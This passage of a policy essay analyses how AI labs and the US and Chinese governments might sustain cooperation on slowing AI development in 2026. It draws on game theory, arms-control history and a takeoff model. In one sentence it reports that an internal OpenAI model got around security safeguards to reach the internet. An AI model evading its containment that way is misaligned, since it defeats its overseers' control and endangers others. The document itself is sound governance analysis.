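The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its agreement with that model doesn't independently confirm it. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

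OpenAI replied the same day with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Eight days later, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) described the two companies as agreeing on measuring but not on the limit.

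Nobody seems to have responded to Anthropic's training delay with a new delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic may therefore have been following OpenAI.

| Step in 2026 | Cost to the lab | Could outsiders check it? | Did a rival match it? |
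|---|---|---|---|
| July employee statement | Almost none | It contained no commitment to check | Staff of several rival labs signed |
| OpenAI's training delay, September | Some lost time | Not easily | Anthropic delayed training in November, for reasons of its own |
| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Small, if private money was available | Yes | No |
| White House Accord | Small | Partly, through external auditors | Six companies signed together |
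| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Loss of secrecy, some embarrassment | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes, by OpenAI about a month after they started |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Perhaps half of a three-month lead | By evaluators with access | Apparently not by early December |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slower research after each new model | By evaluators with access | Apparently not by early December |

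The labs matched each other on the easier steps, but when a step meant slowing down, each lab seems to have acted mainly for its own reasons.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have responded to each other more readily over trade than over AI safety. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and many other products. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both governments suspended these measures for a year. Each side had retaliated and then matched the other's restraint, much like a conditional cooperator. It helped that a company notices at once when its supplies stop, whereas a government can't easily tell whether a foreign lab has slowed down.

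The US and Chinese governments described AI development in opposite terms. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and three days later China proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. China gave up little by making the proposal, and cooperation would have suited it as the country that was behind, so the proposal is poor evidence that China would slow down.

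During a state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show that either side is holding back. Also in September, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as standard, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

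Distrust limits the cooperation that Amodei supports. He wants American labs to slow down together and Washington to negotiate with Beijing, but he also wants to keep the controls on chip exports, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the earlier race model, this distrust is a high value of d, the share of the world's value that a player thinks a rival's success would destroy. A leader can have a high d for China and a low d for OpenAI, and so be willing to slow down only while China stays well behind.

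Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and resume only if talks fail. This is close to how a conditional cooperator plays the first round of a repeated game, but nobody has tested how Beijing would respond.

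### Cooperation, self-interest or advertising

Conditional cooperation best fits how the labs have dealt with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave them access first, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, and it did so about two months later. If OpenAI had wanted only to exploit a more open rival, it could have read METR's reports on Anthropic without giving evaluators access itself.

Delays in training are weaker evidence that labs respond to each other. OpenAI paused or delayed training in July and September after failures of its own systems. Anthropic delayed training two months later, but Amodei cited the security and alignment of its next model, not OpenAI's restraint. Both labs might have slowed down because of that summer's alarming incidents, regardless of what the other did. Fernández Domingos and Han also had difficulty telling whether their players were responding to each other.

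Self-interest under shared danger explains more of the sequence. Like the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the real labs began to talk about slowing down as the danger became clearer, then invited evaluators in. They had commercial reasons to worry, because a model that hacks other companies can lead to lawsuits and bans, and Anthropic had just lost twenty days of sales to a government order. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so even a selfish firm could agree to it.

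Concern for the public may be an equally real motive. Unselfish labs that feared rivals would exploit their restraint would have asked for the same evaluators and common rules as selfish ones, so most of these events don't help us tell the two motives apart. Better evidence would be a lab holding back when the danger fell mainly on other people and no rival or evaluator could see what it did, but outsiders would seldom hear of such a case.

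Critics suspect that calls to slow down serve the leading companies' own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf asks, in effect, why Amodei didn't delay the sale if he was so worried. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the leader from competitors. Smaller labs told Nolan they had a similar concern about the government's secret review, which they feared would steer customers towards approved models from the largest companies.

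The argument behind this suspicion is simple. Suppose a rival needs three months to reach the leader's present level. If both labs halve their speed, the rival needs six months. Slowing every lab equally therefore leaves the gap in capability unchanged but gives the leader longer to profit from it.

Critics also say the leader offered little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticizes a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted because it would have overridden so many state laws that passing nothing might have been as good. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to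 go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), welcomes that but doubts the company's larger strategy, since a lab that races to set a good example also pushes others to race.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The rise is consistent with the delay costing Anthropic little or helping its reputation. But the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and had dipped below their offer price the week before, so one morning's trading can't settle whether the delay did either.

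Commercial advantage doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since a slowdown that protected Anthropic's lead would have hurt both of them. They may have agreed because saying so required no sacrifice, which would also explain the July statement and much of the accord. This is a poorer explanation of what Anthropic did in November, when it moved its own staff, held back models it could have sold, and gave rivals at least six weeks to catch up.

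Even so, a lab may make a sacrifice out of self-interest. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them to compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, some restraint benefits the lab that adopts it, and other labs will match it out of self-interest. But this works only for practices that recruits and customers can see and are willing to reward, and if a lab falls six months behind, they may reward capability more.

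The first months of 2027 should be more informative. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and expects to begin training its next model that month. If OpenAI or Google then gave up several weeks of training, without having had an accident that would explain the delay, that would be the first good evidence of one lab reciprocating another's restraint even when this substantially slowed its own work.

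## Which ways of sustaining cooperation could work for labs and states?

By early December 2026, no lab seemed to have responded to a rival's delay by delaying too. Assurance that rivals would also delay might be enough to change that if the labs are in a stag hunt, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs would have to change.

### Talk and promises

In experiments, people cooperate much more when they can talk, even though nonbinding promises would not change what selfish players do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average player who can talk cooperates more than about 84 percent of players who can't. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than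 for written messages (0.46).

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) compared nine features of such games and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. But its supplement reports an average effect of only 0.46 standard deviations for communication, based on 191 comparisons in 76 studies. Results varied so widely that communication would probably lower cooperation in about one new comparison in five. It helped most where the players' interests conflicted most, though groups seem to benefit less from it than individuals do.

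Promises seem to matter more than information. Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2006) found that players who could only announce numbers to each other cooperated no more than players who could not communicate, while those who could chat cooperated much more.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against an AI chatbot. One chat before play raised cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and chatting before every round added less than 1 percentage point. The earlier experiment they modeled theirs on, which was between humans, found that talking beforehand raised cooperation by 53 points. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, and the models of repeated races depend on such threats.

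Conditions in that experiment favored cooperation. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and a selfish player needed to be only about 27 percent confident in a partner to try cooperating. Talk therefore had to help players coordinate, as it did in *Communication increases cooperation among students* (2025), where pairs in a stag hunt got better at choosing the stag together only if they could talk.

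Talking can still help people cooperate when the stakes are large. Contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* talked before playing a variant of the prisoner's dilemma for an average of more than $20,000. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) found that slightly more than half of them cooperated, although they may have cooperated more because an audience was watching.

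Direct conversation works best, but labs are badly placed to use it. Their executives mostly address each other through essays and interviews, and private meetings about slowing down are risky under antitrust law. Diplomats can meet whenever their governments want, but a government can't bind its successor and has no easy way to check whether another is keeping a promise about secret research.

### What to call the game

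A simpler idea is to describe the situation differently. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. The payoffs were identical, but cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game. People who knew the players could not predict which of them would cooperate.

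That comparison had only 48 participants, and later results are weaker. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists four later experiments that compared a communal name with a financial one and reported the difference. The largest, with 448 participants, found a gain of 18.5 points, and the others found a gain of 10.7 and losses of 0.5 and 8.9. The average across all five experiments, weighted by number of participants, is a gain of about 14 points, but more than half of the participants come from the largest one.

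The same paper also reports an experiment with 188 participants in Zurich. In a one-shot public goods game, the game's name made no significant difference. But over ten rounds, participants gave an average of 11.2 of their 20 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. The name mainly affected people classed as prosocial by a separate test. Their contributions fell only from 76 to 67 percent of their points in the Community Game, but from 49 to 29 percent in the Wall Street Game.

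The evidence suggests that a game's name changes what players expect of others rather than making them kinder. When Tore Ellingsen and others (2012) had players move one after the other, so that the second player knew what the first had done, the name no longer mattered. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), participants gave more when the game had the Wall Street name, but this difference also disappeared once the researchers controlled for the players' beliefs. The effect may not be universal, since *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women responded strongly to the name and men did not.

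If names work by changing expectations, they can help only players who would cooperate if they trusted each other more. In the stag hunt version of the RAND game, for example, a country that was 60 percent confident that its rival would hold back would cross the two-thirds threshold for cooperating if a new description raised its confidence by 14 points.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can make governments feel insecure and encourage them to cut corners. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready, but by then the United States was building hundreds. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI as a shared undertaking instead of a race.

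Vivid descriptions of disaster may work in the other direction. The Center for Humane Technology says President Reagan credited *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing his thinking on nuclear strategy. In the models, this corresponds to a larger loss from a catastrophe.

In 2026, labs began to talk about "pacing" instead of winning, but a competitor can see whether their conduct changed too. Governments could try diplomatic language. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* mentions a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in a game described as international negotiations than in one described as economic bargaining. But politicians gain votes and budgets by promising to win a race. Students who hear a game's name for the first time are also probably easier to influence than officials who have spent years studying their rival.

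### Seeing what rivals do

Satellites ended the missile gap by replacing rumor with a count. To see how quickly monitoring has to work, suppose labs A and B have agreed to be careful. A lab that cheats gets 5 points a round until its rival notices, and 1 point a round after that. If noticing takes L rounds, and each round has a probability p of being followed by another, a selfish lab will keep the agreement as long as

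p^L ≥ 1/2.

The agreement survives a delay of up to six rounds when p is 90 percent, but only two when p is 75 percent. Inspectors therefore have to be faster the nearer the race is to its end. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities can undermine pacing for a similar reason.

Arms control succeeded mainly where negotiators limited things that the other side could count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers each had, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. They did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both sides then added more. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge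 biological weapons program while it was a member.

Advanced chips and the data centers that house them are the easiest things to count in AI. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what those chips are used for.

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including its code and data.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the recorded training to see whether the results match.

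Inspectors can catch violations by checking a small random sample of chips. If a lab uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, and inspecting any of those chips always reveals it, a random sample of 300 chips will catch the lab about 95 percent of the time. But this works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are, since they can't sample chips in a data center they don't know about.

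Even if inspections of training runs were perfect, a lab could keep its runs below an agreed size and still gain capability by using a better algorithm, much as adding warheads made each launcher more dangerous. Inspections also wouldn't show whether the resulting model was safe, or whether the lab was using its existing models to speed up research.

Evaluators who work inside a lab can see more of this, including unreleased models, so monitoring is more promising for labs than for states. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its research plans. They could more easily agree to count chips and report large training runs, if they found a way to do so without exposing secrets.

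Detection also has to lead to a response. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 treaty, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Pledges that take effect together

A lab that fears being the only one to slow down can make its pledge conditional. Suppose labs A and B are each offered a contract to be careful that takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because without the contract both will rush. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. So signing never hurts A, even if A is selfish and expects the worst of B. But the contract must be binding, because each lab would still gain by breaking it.

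Another problem arises with more players, which the economist Scott Barrett analyzed for environmental treaties in 1994. It can be illustrated with the earlier public goods game, in which four players have 10 units each and the experimenter doubles the pot.

| Players in the pact | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | No outsiders |

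A pact of three can hold because, if one member leaves, the other two gain nothing by contributing and stop, which cuts the leaver's payoff from 15 to 10. A pact of all four doesn't hold, because a member who leaves can count on the other three to continue, and the leaver's payoff rises from 20 to 25. Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties tend to have few members when cooperation would bring the largest gains.

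A minimum participation rule can help. If the pact takes effect only when all four players sign, each gets 20 if everyone signs and 10 if anyone refuses, so each signs. But a player may suspect that the other three would go ahead even if it refused, since they would then get 15 each instead of 10.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used such a rule. It took effect once it had been ratified by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. It also required members to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so staying out meant losing more trade as membership grew. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

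Ozone was an easier problem than AI in important ways. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, and manufacturers could sell the substitutes. A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty saved some money but didn't win a decisive lead over the members, whereas a lab that stays out of a pact to slow down AI might win one.

In experiments by Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021), people negotiated contributions to a public good. Groups achieved more when they negotiated one commitment for everybody than when each member made an individual pledge. With a common commitment, a player who agrees to do more gets the others to do more too. The labs' own safety frameworks resemble individual pledges.

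Requiring every leading lab to sign the contract is realistic because there are only a few of them. The US government could copy the trade rule by denying chips or public contracts to a lab that refused. The labs' main difficulty is making the contract binding, because a court might treat it as an illegal agreement among competitors.

A useful pact between states must include both the United States and China, so either can block it. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, which weakens the threat of cutting off trade, but it could offer to ease those restrictions in return for restraint.

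### Sanctions and rewards

According to the supplement to Jin and colleagues' paper, the option to punish raises cooperation by 0.60 standard deviations on average, and the option to reward raises it by 0.46. The estimate for rewards comes from far fewer studies. Punishment also often lowers earnings, which these figures don't measure.

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts list ways AI developers could sanction a reckless competitor, such as refusing to share knowledge with it or damaging its reputation so that it can't recruit. An institution could instead control access to a common pool of knowledge and computing tools. The paper recommends that penalties grow with the violation, and cites research in which the most efficient policy starts by rewarding cooperators and switches to punishing defectors once most players cooperate.

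Han and others tested such incentives in two later papers, using the race model in which unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. In 2021 they found that punishment can slow reckless developers but also suppress useful innovation. At a 10 percent risk of a setback, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as much as two safe ones. A regulator who forced both to be safe would therefore cut their earnings by about a quarter. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem.

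These conclusions might not hold if a setback could also harm the public. Slowing a low-risk race might then be worthwhile, and a reward that made every careful lab faster could leave less time for safety research.

In 2022 they proposed a compromise in which developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those who break their promise face sanctions. In their model of a short race, this led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk, because developers could decline to make the promise when speed was harmless. The scheme requires someone to detect and penalize broken promises, and making the promise must bring some benefit, or reckless labs will stay out.

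Labs are poor enforcers because a rival may see even a deserved punishment as an attack. A government can penalize labs without arousing as much suspicion, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could take models off the market. But a government has to judge the risk correctly to avoid punishing labs for moving fast when it does no harm.

No such authority exists above states, so they may have to rely on rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. Paying the laggard money fails because the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so the leader continues to have a reason to comply.

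When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the competitors is neither too large nor too small. The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager cite as a precedent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have, although alliances also explain some of that restraint.

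In AI, safe knowledge is hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. A power reactor is different from a bomb, but a discovery that improves a medical model may also improve a military one. The United States also already accuses Chinese companies of taking knowledge from American models, so offering them more would be politically hard.

### A smaller prize or a common speed limit

Sanctions are meant to restrain players, but they leave the reward for finishing first in place. Another approach is to reduce that reward.

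In Armstrong and colleagues' model, requiring the winner to give the losers a fixed share of the prize can lead every team to take every precaution. With two teams, if μ = 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's, this happens once the loser gets at least a third. With five teams, the split has to be almost equal, with about 24 percent for the winner and 19 percent for each of the others.

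Some labs have considered sharing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Promises to share money are easier to enforce than promises to share power, because a court can make a company pay, but nobody could make a state share military dominance it had gained from AI.

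Gan estimates how much the prize matters and compares sharing it with limiting speed. His model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Meanwhile, each year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

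A head start improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee a win. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. On a scale where 1 unit is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, three labs deciding together would wait if the month removed 0.25 units, which covers the cost of getting their profits later. A racing lab would wait only if the month removed 8.3 units. Of these, 0.25 covers the same cost, 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

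The table shows what the labs do under different rules. The two lengths marked "about" follow from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Rule | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety but chooses its own speed | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
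| An early arrival improves the odds half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Being early brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Audits alone do not slow the race because a lab still gains as much by arriving a month earlier. If auditors got every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the danger would fall, but labs would respond by putting more into capability research too. The same share under a common rule would bring the risk down to 4 percent. Gan applies this argument to the White House Accord.

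If one lab restrains itself alone, risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would if a common rule held every lab to the same restraint. Its two rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, but either can still cause the catastrophe. A voluntary common pace wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Making the prize smaller lowers the risk more. Sharing the prize equally would give the result in the row where being early brings no prize. Cutting the prize by two thirds, for example by taxing the winner, would lower the risk to 49 percent, the same as halving the advantage of arriving early.

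If labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they could move at the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, they would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The contest therefore dominates the 8.3 units partly because of this assumption.

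The contest's share of the difference in risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making labs count all the danger they add closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

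There is even more reason to be cautious about the 69-month figure. Computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it grows about 2,900-fold under the common rule, while almost none of it goes into better AI models. Investors would be unlikely to fund that growth. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is more realistic, and it still leaves a 47 percent risk.

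American labs could accept a common limit more easily than a unilateral one because it would not change their ranking, but they would need the government to impose it or to protect them from antitrust suits. Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A common limit between states is difficult for the same reasons as the other mechanisms. It requires trust, a way to count computing power, and a response to cheating before the race is over.

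| Mechanism | Best evidence | Condition | Fit for labs | Fit for states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk and promises | Meta-analyses find gains of 0.46 to 1.01 standard deviations | Players prefer mutual restraint or dislike breaking their word | Moderate. Antitrust law discourages private talks. | Moderate. Diplomats can meet, but secret work is hard to check. |
| A less competitive description | About 14 points more cooperation across five uneven experiments | Players are close to trusting each other enough | Weak unless conduct changes too | Weak. Leaders gain from promising to win. |
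| Monitoring | Arms control worked best for things that each side could count | Inspectors find cheating before it decides the race | Good. Evaluators already work inside two labs. | Moderate for chips and large training runs, poor for algorithms |
| Conditional pledges | The Montreal Protocol and experiments on common commitments | The pledge is binding and staying out is costly | Good if the law allows it, since few labs need to sign | Difficult. The United States and China must both join. |
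| Sanctions and rewards | Meta-analysis finds gains of 0.60 for punishment and 0.46 for rewards. Han and colleagues' models warn of overregulation. | The enforcer judges risk correctly and others trust its motives | Good if a government enforces them, poor between rivals | Sanctions invite retaliation. Sharing technology may work if the gap is moderate. |
| Sharing the prize | In Gan's model, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent if being early brings no prize | The winner can't keep everything afterward | Moderate. Courts and taxes can reach profits. | Poor. Nobody can make a dominant state share power. |
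| A common speed limit | In Gan's model, risk falls to 6 percent, or to 47 percent with a one-year limit on delay | The limit binds every serious competitor | Moderate, with government backing | Difficult without verification |
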